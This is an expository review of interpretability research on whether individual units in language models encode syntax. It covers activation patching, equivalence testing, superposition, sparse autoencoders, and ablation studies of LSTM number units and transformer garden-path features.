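Agreement is easy to test by patching because it determines which verb form should come next. Complexity doesn't determine any particular word. After both *The reporter that attacked the senator* and *The reporter that the senator attacked*, the model should predict a main verb such as *admitted*. A unit could tell the model exactly which kind of clause it has just read, and swapping the unit's activation between the sentences might still leave the next word unchanged. To test a unit that responds to complexity, a researcher has to name a behaviour it might affect. These are three possibilities:

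| Behaviour | Pair of inputs | Expected next words |
|---|---|---|
| expecting a main verb after the clause | The reporter that the senator attacked / The reporter and the senator attacked | *was* / *him* |
| making that verb agree with its subject | The reporter that the senator attacked / The reporters that the senator attacked | *was* / *were* |
| keeping track of who attacked whom | either full reporter sentence, followed by *The person who was attacked was the* | *senator* / *reporter* |

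The pair in the top row is based on *The boy who the man liked* and *The boy and the man liked*, which Boguraev and colleagues used. It suits the 2023 proposal well because the two inputs differ in only one word and only one of them has an embedded clause.

The researcher would choose units that respond more strongly to object clauses than to subject clauses, using sentences with other nouns and verbs. The next step is to patch those units from the *and* input into the *that* input, from the fourth word on, where the words are the same. The outcome to measure is

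S = ln(probability of *was* / probability of *him*)

Suppose S is 3 for the *that* input, −2 for the *and* input, and 2.5 for the *that* input after patching. The patch has produced (3 − 2.5)/(3 + 2), or 10%, of the difference in S between the two inputs. Patching in the other direction should raise S.

Several controls would make the result easier to interpret:

- Patch a matched set of units that don't respond to clause type, as in a well-controlled ablation. Their effect should be smaller.
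- Patch the selected units between *Yesterday the senator* and *Yesterday the senator attacked*, at the last word. These inputs also favour *was* and *him* respectively, but have no relative clause. An equally large effect would suggest that the units influence the choice between verbs and pronouns in general.
- Patch them between *The suspect that the police arrested* and *The suspect that the police admired*. Both need a main verb next, so a large change in S would suggest that the units respond to how surprising the clause is, or that patching disrupts the model.

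If the selected units passed these controls, the researcher could conclude that they help the model predict a main verb after an object relative clause. This is a much narrower claim than saying they encode syntactic complexity. To support a broader claim, the same units would also have to affect the other behaviours in the table, in other constructions and with more deeply nested clauses.

If patching had no effect, the researcher should check whether the units' activations differ between the *that* and *and* inputs. The original contrast selected units that respond differently to object clauses and subject clauses, but some of them may not respond differently to an object clause and two nouns joined by *and*. For those units, the test would not show whether the model uses their response.

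## Does a unit without a response difference play no part in syntax?

The second half of the rule that Wang and colleagues proposed is that a unit plays no part in encoding syntax if it isn't significantly more active on complex sentences. Most units will fail a strict test, so a researcher who followed the rule would set most of the model aside.

### When can a researcher say there is no difference?

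A nonsignificant difference may only mean that the experiment used too few sentences. To show that complexity has at most a negligible effect on a unit's response, a researcher needs an equivalence test. The researcher first decides which effect sizes (d) would be negligible, for example anything between −0.2 and 0.2. The effect counts as negligible if the 90% confidence interval for d lies entirely inside that range.

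| Sentences of each kind | Observed d | 90% interval | Significant difference? | Negligible difference? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | −0.13 to 0.33 | no | not shown |
| 1,000 | 0 | −0.07 to 0.07 | no | yes |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 0.03 to 0.17 | yes | yes |
| 1,000 | 0.3 | 0.23 to 0.37 | yes | no |

With 100 sentences of each kind, the interval is wider than the negligible range, so no unit's difference could be shown to be negligible. Under the 2023 rule, the unit in the first row would still count as uninvolved in syntax. The unit in the third row has a difference that is statistically significant but negligible in size, which can happen in any large sample.

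An equivalence test is the right way to support a claim that two averages are the same. But a unit can have the same average response to both kinds of sentence and still be essential for the model to tell them apart.

### Two units that work together

Let s be 0 for a simple sentence and 1 for a complex one. Let z be a quantity unrelated to syntax, such as one that represents the sentence's topic, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 10 across sentences. Unit u has the value z + s, and unit v has the value z.

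| Sentence | s | z | u | v | u − v |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| simple | 0 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| complex | 1 | −7 | −6 | −7 | 1 |
| simple | 0 | −3 | −3 | −3 | 0 |
| complex | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |

On average, u is 1 higher on complex sentences, which is a tenth of its standard deviation. With 100 sentences of each kind, its expected t is 0.7. Unit v shows no difference however many sentences we use. If we guess from u alone whether a sentence is complex, we'll be right 52% of the time, and from v alone 50%. But u − v equals s on every sentence, so we can use the two units together to tell without error whether a sentence is complex.

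A transformer can easily do this subtraction. If u and v are dimensions of the residual stream, an MLP neuron that multiplies u by 1 and v by −1 will have an activation of s. That neuron would show a response difference in any contrast between complex and simple sentences, even though it depends on v, which would never show one. If we set v to zero, the neuron receives z + s and distinguishes complex from simple sentences no better than u alone.

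If the two sentences in each minimal pair have the same z, u differs by exactly 1 in every pair, so a paired test easily detects the difference. The test misses v, which is the same in both sentences. Activation patching also misses v, because copying it from one sentence to the other changes nothing. Showing that the neuron depends on v requires an intervention that disturbs z, such as ablation.

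The model can't recover s without v, so v plays a part in syntax. By itself, though, v carries no information about complexity, so it doesn't encode syntax.

Brain researchers face the same problem when they train a classifier on many measurements at once. *Decoding Vigilance with NIRS* warns that a channel can receive a strong weight only because its noise helps "clean" other channels. In the fMRI study *Noise correlations in the human brain and their impact on pattern classification*, a classifier gave higher weights to voxels with higher noise correlations, although the relationship was weak (an average rank correlation of 0.045). *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (2014) points out that a surgeon deciding which tissue to remove needs to know where a function originates, which a large weight may not show.

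The example proves that units like v are possible. It doesn't show how common they are in trained language models.

### Averages that hide a response

A unit can also respond strongly to syntax but have the same average response on both sides of a contrast. For example, a unit might be +1 when the subject is singular and −1 when it is plural. If half of the sentences on each side have plural subjects, the unit averages 0 on both sides, or 1 on both sides if we take absolute values. Yet the model may rely on this unit to make every verb agree with its subject.

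Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found neurons in Llama 3.1 8B for which the sign of the activation matters. MLP neurons in this model can have negative activations because each multiplies two weighted sums. Neuron 12056 in layer 19 is negative on plural subjects in English, such as *they*, and positive, less consistently, on what seem to be plural forms of the verb "to be able to" in Spanish and Portuguese. A researcher who dropped the signs would group these two cases together.

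Timing can hide a response too. Imagine a unit that is active only at the verb of a relative clause:

| Version | Word 4 | Word 5 | Word 6 | Average of nine words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The reporter that attacked the senator admitted the error. | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.11 |
| The reporter that the senator attacked admitted the error. | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.11 |

The unit's average activation and its activation at the last word are the same in both versions. But the position where the unit is active shows whether *senator* came before or after the verb, which distinguishes the two clause types. *Spike-timing-dependent ensemble encoding by non-classically responsive cortical neurons* reports a similar result in rats. Neurons with no obvious change in average firing rate still carried significant information about sounds and decisions in the timing of their spikes. Word position in a model corresponds to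 spike timing, so a researcher can avoid overlooking such a unit by comparing activations word by word.

### Many weak responses

Small response differences in many units can add up to a large one. If N units each have an effect size of d and vary independently, their sum has an effect size of d√N. With 1,600 units and a d of 0.1, that is 4, enough to classify 98% of sentences correctly. But with 100 sentences of each kind, only about 11% of those units would show a significant difference, even without a correction for multiple tests. With a Bonferroni correction, hardly any would, and a researcher who ruled out units without a significant difference would conclude that the group played no part in syntax.

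Neurons that individually show no significant response difference can still carry information as a group. *Sucrose intensity coding and decision-making in rat gustatory cortices* found that, in rats tasting sugar water, such neurons together predicted the sugar's concentration better than chance. The paper considers that each neuron may have a difference too inconsistent to reach significance, or that spike timing may carry the information. A smaller group of selective neurons carried more information than these neurons did. *Encoding of facial features by single neurons in the human amygdala* also found that, when people looked at eyes or mouths, neurons whose individual responses didn't distinguish the two could partly distinguish them as a group.

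The closest experiment on syntax in language models is by Arps, Samih and colleagues (2022), in *Probing for Constituency Structure in Neural Language Models*. They trained a classifier to label each word as the beginning, middle or end of a constituent (a group of words that forms a phrase, such as *the senator*), or as a phrase of its own. The classifier's accuracy was 95.9% with all the neurons of RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, about 27 percentage points higher than with a randomly weighted BERT.

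Arps and colleagues then ranked the neurons by their importance to the classifier and trained new classifiers on the top, the bottom or a random selection. The choice made very little difference, and any 20 to 30% of the neurons were enough to match the full set. So a neuron near the bottom of a ranking can still belong to a group from which phrase structure is easy to read. But by their count RoBERTa has nearly 10,000 neurons across its layers, so 20% is about 2,000. The experiment doesn't show that phrase structure can be read from a few neurons, or that RoBERTa itself reads it from all these groups.

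Arps and colleagues also replaced up to two thirds of the words with others that occur in the same grammatical contexts, which produced nonsense such as *Tata Helpern s chairman plus Elsevier Ohls*. A classifier trained and tested on this text was still right 90.2% of the time, so it didn't depend mainly on meaning. The top 10% of neurons for the original text and for this text overlapped by 20.7%, compared with the 10% expected by chance. They conclude that different neurons capture syntax and meaning. But if the classifier can work with almost any large group of neurons, the ranking may be partly arbitrary, and two rankings from separate samples of the original text might not overlap much either. Comparing two such rankings would show how much of the change comes from meaning.

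### Do selective units matter more?

If unresponsive units did nothing, a network would lose little when they were gone. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, tested a version of this claim on networks that classify images. They measured each unit's selectivity as

selectivity = (m1 − m2) / (m1 + m2)

where m1 is its average activation on the class of image that activates it most, and m2 is its average on all other classes. A unit that averages 3 on one class and 1 on the rest has a selectivity of 0.5.

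Morcos and colleagues then set units to zero and measured the damage. In a network that recognises handwritten digits, the correlation between selectivity and damage was only 0.095. In networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, it was −0.428, so less selective units tended to matter more. Early layers produced most of the negative correlation, and later layers showed no relationship. They suggest that studying highly selective units may be misleading, but they didn't test selectivity for features other than the image's class. Syntax in a language model is more like one of those untested features, since the model outputs a word, not a label for the sentence's structure.

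Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, showed that overall accuracy can hide what a selective unit does. One unit in a network that recognises 365 kinds of place responded to beds. Removing it lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but lowered accuracy on youth hostels by 23 points and on bedrooms by 15. A drop of 0.2 points across 365 classes adds up to about 73 points, so these two classes account for roughly half the total. Across units, selectivity predicted the size of the largest drop on any single class, but not greater overall damage. The largest of 365 drops will be large partly by chance, but the classes with the largest drops also matched what the units responded to.

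The two results are compatible. A researcher who ablates a unit in a language model and looks only at the model's average score could likewise miss the unit's role in one rare construction.

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, point out that ablation can't show whether a network needs selective units at all, because it removes them from a network that has learned to rely on them. They changed the training objective to penalise selectivity. In ResNet20 trained on CIFAR-10, this reduced average selectivity by a factor of about 20 and accuracy by only about 2%. In another network, lowering selectivity improved accuracy by more than 2%. They also found that the selectivity hadn't simply moved from single units to combinations of units. So a network can classify images well when hardly any of its units prefer a class. This is weaker evidence about an ordinary network,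 which may depend on selective units even though a differently trained one can do well without them.

Leavitt and Morcos describe the early results on language as hard to reconcile. In one study, ablating units selective for linguistic features did more harm than ablating less selective ones, while another found unclear effects from ablating a well-known neuron that responds to sentiment. In later experiments with larger models by Kryvosheieva's and Tsvilodub's groups, ablating responsive units did more damage than ablating controls, but ablating the unresponsive controls in Tsvilodub's experiment still did about three quarters as much damage.

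### More features than units

A model may need to represent many more properties of text than it has units. It can do this by giving each property, or feature, its own direction and letting the directions overlap. Researchers call this superposition. Here two units represent three features:

| Feature present | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| question | 1 | 0 |
| object clause | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| French | −0.5 | −0.87 |

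To test for a feature, a later neuron multiplies each unit's value by the matching entry in that feature's row and adds the results. The sum is 1 if the feature is present and −0.5 if one of the others is, and the neuron can turn negative values into zero. If an object clause occurs in French, the units are at −1 and 0, and the tests for the two features each give only 0.5. The scheme therefore works best when few features occur together.

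An object clause raises unit 2's response and lowers unit 1's, compared with sentences that have none of the three features. Only unit 2 would count under the 2023 rule, although unit 1 contributes a quarter of the total in the test for object clauses.

A direction in a real model can involve thousands of units. The residual stream of Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 dimensions. If a feature were spread evenly over them, each would change by 1/64 of the feature's size. If the other variation in each unit had a standard deviation equal to the feature's size, d would be about 0.016, and a researcher would need about 205,000 sentences of each kind before a typical unit reached a t of 5. All 4,096 units could look unresponsive in an ordinary experiment, even though a contrast along the feature's direction would have a d of 1.

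Sparse autoencoders are an attempt to find such directions. An autoencoder turns a vector of activations x into a longer list of feature activations:

f = g(W(x − b) + c)

The function g usually turns negative values into zero. Training sets the weights W and the constants b and c so that a second set of weights can rebuild x from the list of features, while most features stay at zero on any given input. Arora's group used autoencoders with eight times as many features as the vector has dimensions, or 32,768 for each vector in Llama 3.1 8B.

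Marks and colleagues used sparse autoencoder features to trace how models make verbs agree with their subjects. The resulting circuits were attractive because they needed few parts, which seemed to have recognisable meanings. But sparse autoencoders also find such features in transformers with random weights, so a recognisable meaning is weak evidence that training produced the feature, let alone that the model uses it.

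### The case for neurons

Arora and colleagues argue that researchers gave up on neurons too early. They tested Llama 3.1 8B on the agreement benchmark from Marks and colleagues, which includes two kinds of sentence with an object clause, such as *The athlete that the managers like*, followed by *does* or *do*. For each of four sentence types they used 300 pairs to choose neurons and 40 new pairs to test them. The score for each neuron was

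score = (difference in activation between the two sentences) × slope

where the slope is how quickly the model's preference for the right verb changes with the neuron's activation. So a response difference is one factor in the score, and the other estimates whether the difference has any effect. They calculated the slopes on a simplified copy of the model, in which linear steps replace the nonlinear ones, and tested the chosen neurons in the original.

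In a model with 458,752 MLP neurons, the researchers fixed all but about 200 at their average values, and the model kept nearly all of its preference for the right verb. When they fixed only those 200 instead, the model lost nearly all of that preference. The circuits were about as small as those made of autoencoder features. Two smaller experiments with Gemma 2 models gave similar results.

Earlier comparisons made neurons look worse partly because they measured the dimensions of the MLP's output, after it has combined its neurons into one vector, rather than the neurons themselves. Circuits made of those dimensions were about 100 times larger. Arora and colleagues suggest that the model encourages features to line up with neurons by applying its nonlinear function to each neuron separately. The output has no such step. This is a reason for caution about the many contrasts that rank dimensions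 of the residual stream, which is a sum of such outputs.

The result also suggests that the model relied on few units like v among the neurons that were fixed. Fixing v at its average would have prevented the model from recovering s, but the model still chose the right verbs with nearly all its neurons fixed. However, the test sentences came from a few templates, and the averages apparently came from the same sentences. If z hardly varies within a template, fixing v there does no harm, although it might in ordinary text. The circuit also contains only MLP neurons, so the attention components presumably worked as usual.

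Syntactic information could be spread widely across a model even if a particular decision depends on few neurons, because a classifier can read information that the model itself doesn't use. The finding about 200 neurons could therefore be consistent with the finding by Arps and colleagues that phrase structure can be read from almost any 2,000 neurons. The experiments also used different models and tasks.

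Arora and colleagues also found one neuron that has a large effect on its own. The model answers *Austin* when asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. By rescaling a single neuron in layer 23, they changed the top answer from the capital to the state in most of 50 such questions. This result makes single neurons harder to dismiss, but the task concerns facts about states rather than grammar. The evidence from the agreement circuits is for groups of neurons. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that reasonably complete circuits still contain too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

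### Contrasts on learned features

A researcher could run the 2023 contrast on autoencoder features instead of neurons. A feature equal to u − v would respond perfectly to complexity, so the researcher would not wrongly dismiss both units. But an autoencoder may not learn that feature. In the two-unit example, z accounts for about 99.9% of the variation in u and v. An autoencoder that kept only z could rebuild both values almost exactly, so training would do little to make it learn a feature for s.

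As with a neuron, a feature's stronger response to object clauses could come from surprisal or from the choice of verbs, and the model might not use the feature. The autoencoder also rebuilds the activations imperfectly, and the information of interest may be in the part it leaves out.

A feature without a response difference may still play a part in syntax. Arora and colleagues mention absorption, in which a specific feature takes over some of the cases that a general one should cover. A feature for object clauses might not activate on *the suspect that the police arrested* because another feature already responds to police arresting people. A contrast built from such sentences would show no difference in the object-clause feature, even if the model used it for every other object clause.

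## What evidence has supported a claim that a unit handles syntax?

Few studies have traced a syntactic ability to individual units. *The Grammar of Transformers* (2026), a systematic review, classified 140 papers on the mechanisms behind syntax in transformers, and most examined fully trained models at a global level, such as the whole residual stream. Two studies that went beyond this level, an older one on an LSTM and a newer one on transformers, each combined several kinds of evidence.

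### How an LSTM stores a value

Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019), in *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, studied how an LSTM makes a verb agree with a distant subject. They used the Wikipedia-trained network that Chien and colleagues later measured, which has two layers of 650 units.

Each unit stores a number C. At every word, three gates with values between 0 and 1 control what happens to it:

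C = f × (previous C) + i × (candidate)

output = o × tanh(C)

The forget gate f sets how much of the old value remains, and the input gate i sets how much of a new candidate value is added to it. The tanh function keeps the result between −1 and 1, and the output gate o sets how much of it reaches the rest of the network. The network computes the gates and the candidate from the current input and the layer's outputs at the previous word, so one unit can open or close another unit's gates.

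The invented values below show how a unit could remember that *boy* is singular, with −1 standing for "singular".

| Word | Forget gate | Input gate | Candidate | Stored value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| boy | 0 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| near | 1 | 0 | 0.3 | −1 |
| the | 1 | 0 | −0.2 | −1 |
| cars | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | −1 |

If both gates were at 0.5 when *cars* arrived, the stored value would become −0.05, and the unit would lose the number of *boy*.

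### Removing one unit at a time

Lakretz and colleagues built seven kinds of sentence, from *The boy greets the guy* to *The boy near the car kindly greets the guy*, with 600 sentences for each combination of singular and plural nouns. They counted the network as correct when it gave the right verb form a higher probability than the wrong one. Then they set each of the 1,300 units to zero in turn and repeated the tests.

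Units 776 and 988 stood out. The table gives accuracy on sentences with one noun between the subject and verb. A dash means accuracy fell by less than 10%.

| Sentence | Intact | Without unit 988 | Without unit 776 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The boy near the car greets | 99.2% | – | – |
| The boy near the cars greets | 87.2% | 54.2% | – |
| The boys near the car greet | 92.0% | – | 48.0% |
| The boys near the cars greet | 99.0% | – | 78.3% |

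Removing unit 988 harms performance only on singular subjects and removing unit 776 harms it only on plural ones, which is a double dissociation between two single units. Kryvosheieva and colleagues, by contrast, had to ablate hundreds of units at a time to get an effect. General damage is an unlikely explanation, because removing a unit that the whole network needed would affect both kinds of subject. The usual objection to zeroing, that zero may be an abnormal value for the unit, is also weaker here. Each unit takes large values for only one grammatical number, so zero is probably close to its normal value for the other.

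On natural sentences from a text collection, removing the plural unit lowered accuracy from 93.9% to 75.3%, while removing the singular unit, unit 988, had no similar effect. The researchers could easily have missed unit 988 if they had not also used constructed sentences.

### Two ways of remembering number

The activity of the two units is consistent with the ablation results. Unit 988 takes a negative value at a singular subject and keeps it until the verb, even if a plural noun comes between them. Unit 776 does the same for plural subjects. Each unit has connections of opposite sign to singular and plural verb forms, so its stored value raises the probability of the correct form.

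Neither ablation made much difference to *The boy greets the guy*, so the network must have another way to handle short distances. Lakretz and colleagues trained a classifier to read the subject's number from all the other units when the subject appeared, then applied it to later words. It worked for several words, but its answers were reversed by the second noun because the remaining units had switched to encoding the latest noun's number. The researchers identified ten such short-range units, and removing them lowered accuracy on the easy sentences significantly more than removing ten random units did.

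### A unit that follows the main clause

The number units need a signal for when to store a number and when to release it. To find units that follow sentence structure, Lakretz and colleagues labelled each word with its depth, the number of phrases still open at that point. In *Ten really ecstatic cousins of four teachers are quickly laughing*, depth rises to 6 at *teachers* and drops to 2 at *are*. Depth usually increases with a word's position in the sentence, so they chose 4,033 words for which depth and position were unrelated.

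A regression on the activity of all the units accounted for 85% of the variation in depth in new sentences, and adding word frequency hardly changed the result. The researchers called the few units with unusually large weights "syntax units". When a noun came between subject and verb, accuracy was lower after removing these units together than after removing random sets of the same size (1,000 sets), although the effect was only marginally significant in one of the five tests (p = 0.052).

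This step is the closest either study comes to the 2023 proposal, because it looks for units whose activity varies with a measure of complexity. The researchers could interpret the behaviour of only one of the units it found, unit 1150. This unit becomes more active from the main subject to its verb and drops abruptly immediately after, even when a relative clause with its own verb comes between. It would be better described as marking a main clause whose verb is still to come, which is different from depth. The other syntax units had no clear pattern and no clear connection to the number units, and Lakretz and colleagues allow that these units' functions may not be syntactic.

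The last piece of evidence is unit 1150's connections to the number units, 776 and 988. The weights to their forget gates were 8.1 and 11.2 standard deviations above the average of all incoming weights, and the weights to their input gates were 16.2 and 7.2 standard deviations below it. While unit 1150 is positive, it therefore pushes the forget gates towards 1, which preserves the stored number, and the input gates towards 0, which blocks input from other nouns. When it turns negative after the verb, it does the opposite, so the number units can store a new value.

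### What average activations would have missed

In both reporter sentences, the main subject is the second word and its verb is the seventh. A unit that tracked only the main clause would have the same average response in both, so a researcher who contrasted subject and object relative clauses would conclude that it has no part in syntax. The same unit would probably show a large difference if either sentence were compared with *The reporter attacked the senator and admitted the error*, where the first verb directly follows the subject. The conclusion about unit 1150 could therefore depend on which sentences the researcher chose as the simple ones.

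A contrast between singular and plural subjects would have been better at finding the number units, but it would also have picked out the ten short-range units. Only the ablations and the word-by-word activity showed that the two groups have different functions. Comparing averages could not have revealed that unit 1150 controls the gates of the two number units.

### A prediction about nested clauses

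If so few units carry number over long distances, the network should have trouble when it has to track the number of two subjects at once. In *The reporters that the senator near the guards attacks admit the error*, the long-range units have to hold the number of *reporters* until *admit*, so they can't also hold the number of *senator*. The short-range units will have switched to the number of *guards*. The network should therefore get *attacks* wrong, although *senator* is much closer to its verb than *reporters* is.

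Lakretz, Hupkes and colleagues (2020), in *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans*, tested this in Italian. They first checked that the number units weren't specific to one network. In 20 LSTMs that differed only in their random starting weights, removing three or fewer units was always enough to reduce accuracy on plural subjects to chance when a singular noun came between the subject and the verb. In 19 of the networks, the top unit behaved like a long-range number unit. They also found similar units for grammatical gender. They didn't look for syntax units, so this replication doesn't cover unit 1150.

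The prediction held. When the two subjects differed in number, the Italian network chose the wrong form of the embedded verb more than half the time, but it did better than chance on the main verb. It also did better than chance on the embedded verb when nothing separated that verb from its subject.

The researchers then gave 61 Italian speakers 540 sentences each, one word every half second, and asked them to detect errors. A mismatch between the two subjects affected people more at the embedded verb than at the main verb, as it had the network. Lengthening the embedded clause had increased the effect of the mismatch in the network, but it didn't significantly increase it in people. People also stayed just above chance on the hardest embedded verbs (p = 0.028).

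Lakretz and colleagues suggest that people may have a similar limit but can manage two long-distance links where the network manages one, though this needs further testing. The gap may also depend on practice. The Italian participants practised on 40 sentences before each session and received feedback after every sentence, while the network had neither. According to the review *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024), Lampinen found that even trained participants seem to perform near chance the first few times they meet difficult structures.

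### Do the findings carry over to transformers?

The same failure appears in transformers. *Causal Transformers Perform Below Chance on Recursive Nested Constructions, Unlike Humans* (Lakretz, Desbordes and colleagues, 2021) tested four sizes of GPT-2 on English sentences of this kind. The models made almost no errors on the embedded verb when it directly followed its subject. When three words separated the subject and verb, accuracy fell below chance if the embedded subject was singular and stood between two plural nouns, as in the sentence about the reporters.

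GPT-2 makes much the same errors as the LSTM, evidently through a different mechanism. It has no gates and no stored value for the first subject to occupy, since attention can reach back to either noun. The similar errors therefore don't show that transformers have number units too, and they weaken any inference from people's errors to a mechanism like the LSTM's.

Later studies looked inside transformers. *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages* (2024) found that an attention head in layer 13 of a Gemma model writes the subject's number into the residual stream at the verb's position, along a single direction. MLP neurons in later layers read the number from that direction and promote the correct verb forms. In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) traced subject-verb agreement in the billion-parameter model Pythia-1b to a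 main channel of 18 neurons and one attention head. The same channel handled agreement in sentences with relative clauses and in examples from Wikipedia.

So a transformer can also handle agreement with very few parts, but it doesn't have to carry the subject's number from word to word. That information can stay at the subject's position until an attention head retrieves it. The closest equivalent of unit 1150 would be whatever directs that head to the subject instead of the nearest noun, and neither result shows that a single unit does this.

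Yao and colleagues also followed the model through training. It mastered agreement within the first 2% of training, when two attention heads carried most of the information, but by the end a third head had taken over. A correct account of one stage of training can therefore be wrong about a later one, even if the model's answers have hardly changed.

### Garden-path sentences

Agreement reveals structure only indirectly, through the choice of a verb form. In *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models*, Hanna and Mueller (2024) studied structure more directly, using temporarily ambiguous sentences. In *After the politician signed the bill*, the bill may be what the politician signed, in which case a comma can follow, or the subject of the next clause, in which case *was* can follow. Psychologists call these garden-path sentences because readers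 usually settle on the first reading and slow down when the next word rules it out. The other type that Hanna and Mueller analysed includes *The guitarist knew the song*, where the song is either what he knew or the subject of a clause like *the song was too long*.

The study used 24 sentences of each type, along with versions whose verbs favour one reading, such as *rejected* and *arrived* in place of *signed*. Pythia-70m, a small transformer, preferred a comma after *signed the bill* but *was* after *knew the song*.

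Hanna and Mueller analysed sparse autoencoder features instead of neurons. They estimated how much setting each feature to zero would change the model's preference between the two continuations, and kept the features with the largest effects, 65 for the first type of sentence and 155 for the second. They labelled each one by hand, using the text that activated it most. Most of the features responded to one word, such as *the*, which should not favour either reading. In the upper layers, however, some responded to subjects, some to objects, and some to the ends of subordinate clauses. As expected, object features favoured the comma and subject features favoured *was*.

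To check these labels, the researchers changed the features while the model was running. At *bill*, they set the subject features to 2.0 and the object features to 0. They also moved the end of the clause by switching the relevant features on at *signed* and off at *bill*. After these changes, the model preferred *was*. The opposite changes reversed its preference after *knew the song*, and changing the same number of random features did nothing. The results were similar on nearly 8,000 new sentences of each type.

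The result for the second type was less convincing in Gemma-2-2b, a larger model. The intervention raised the probability of a full stop from 0.000005 to 0.004 and lowered that of *was* to 0.000000001. The full stop became more likely than *was*, but more than 99% of the probability was on other continuations, so the intervention may have disrupted the sentence without producing a coherent second reading.

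### One reading or two?

Features for both readings were active at the same time in Pythia, and Hanna and Mueller conclude that the model represents both. A probe trained to recover sentence structure also gave each reading a moderate probability. However, the probe usually gave the wrong reading some probability even when the verb should have ruled it out, so a nonzero probability is weak evidence that the model is considering a reading. According to *Why are language models less surprised than humans?* (2026), it is poorly understood how many parses either people or language models maintain.

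Hanna and Mueller next examined what happens after the ambiguity is resolved. They gave Gemma sentences such as *The boy fed the chicken smiled* and asked whether the boy fed the chicken. Gemma answered correctly 83.3% of the time for one type of sentence and 70.9% for the other. If it repaired its first reading, the answers should depend on the subject and object features it had already computed. But the features behind the answers overlapped with the earlier ones by 0.2% at most, and changing the earlier ones made little difference to the answers. Gemma also didn't seem to compute a new structure, because the features that most affected the answers only promoted *Yes* or *No*.

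The overlap would probably have been small anyway, because choosing between *Yes* and *No* needs different output features from choosing between a comma and *was*. The interventions are better evidence, but they cover only questions of this kind.

A recent experiment shows that the first reading can also influence how the model reads the next sentence. Ding (2026), in *Language Models Keep Abandoned Analyses*, gave 24 models with up to 70 billion parameters sentences such as *While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods*, followed by the start of a new sentence, *While the nurse washed*. After the garden path, the models were more inclined to treat *the baby* as the object of *washed*. To separate this from the effects of the missing comma and the verb, Ding compared four versions, with *hunted* or *slept* and with or without a comma, and measured the interaction. On average, the interaction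 roughly doubled the odds of the object reading, which was about three quarters of the effect of a sentence in which the man actually hunts the deer.

In a left-to-right model, the activations at *the deer* can't change when the model reads *ran*. Ding used activation patching in nine models to replace them with those from the version with a comma, in which the deer is the subject from the start. This left 37% of the effect on average, and almost none in two of the largest models. Replacing the activations at *ran into the woods* left all of it. When processing later text, the models therefore use the abandoned reading directly from the noun's activations. Ding also found that models didn't answer more comprehension questions wrongly on sentences where the effect was stronger, so questions like Hanna and Mueller's could easily fail to detect it.

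### The evidence by kind

| Kind of evidence | Number and syntax units in an LSTM | Garden-path features in transformers |
|---|---|---|
| Response | word-by-word activity from subject to verb | features active on subjects, objects and clause endings |
| Control for confounds | depth unrelated to word position; word frequency in the regression | the same sentences with verbs that favour one reading |
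| Selectivity | each number unit affects one grammatical number, mainly over long distances | labels based on the most activating text, with no count of exceptions |
| Intervention | each of the 1,300 units removed singly; syntax units also removed as a group | groups of features raised or set to zero, with random features as a control |
| Wiring | measured weights from unit 1150 to the gates | estimated links between features, not tested |
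| New prediction | failure on nested clauses, confirmed in LSTMs and partly in people | reuse of the same features in answering questions, not found |

The evidence for the number units is strong in every row, at least for agreement, but unit 1150 has less support. Lakretz and colleagues removed each unit on its own, and only removing unit 776 or unit 988 consistently brought accuracy close to chance. The evidence for unit 1150's role comes from its activity, its weights, and an ablation of the whole group of syntax units. A direct test would make unit 1150's activity negative in the middle of *The boy near the cars* and check whether unit 988 loses the number of *boy*. The researchers tested the ablated network only on agreement, so these units may have other functions.

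Hanna and Mueller's account is less complete. If their features fully explained the model's preferences, the faithfulness score F would be 1. It was 3.48 and 0.20 for the two types of sentence in Pythia, and 0.23 and 0.07 in Gemma, so important features are missing. The success of their interventions doesn't show that the account is complete, because a change can have the expected effect through an unusual pathway. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* studies this problem by planting artificial pathways in real models and checking which successful interventions fail once those pathways are turned off.

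Raising a subject feature to 2.0 can change many units at once, so even a complete account of the features wouldn't identify a syntax neuron. The experiment supports a claim about the combination of units that changed. Measuring how much any one of them contributes would require a separate intervention.
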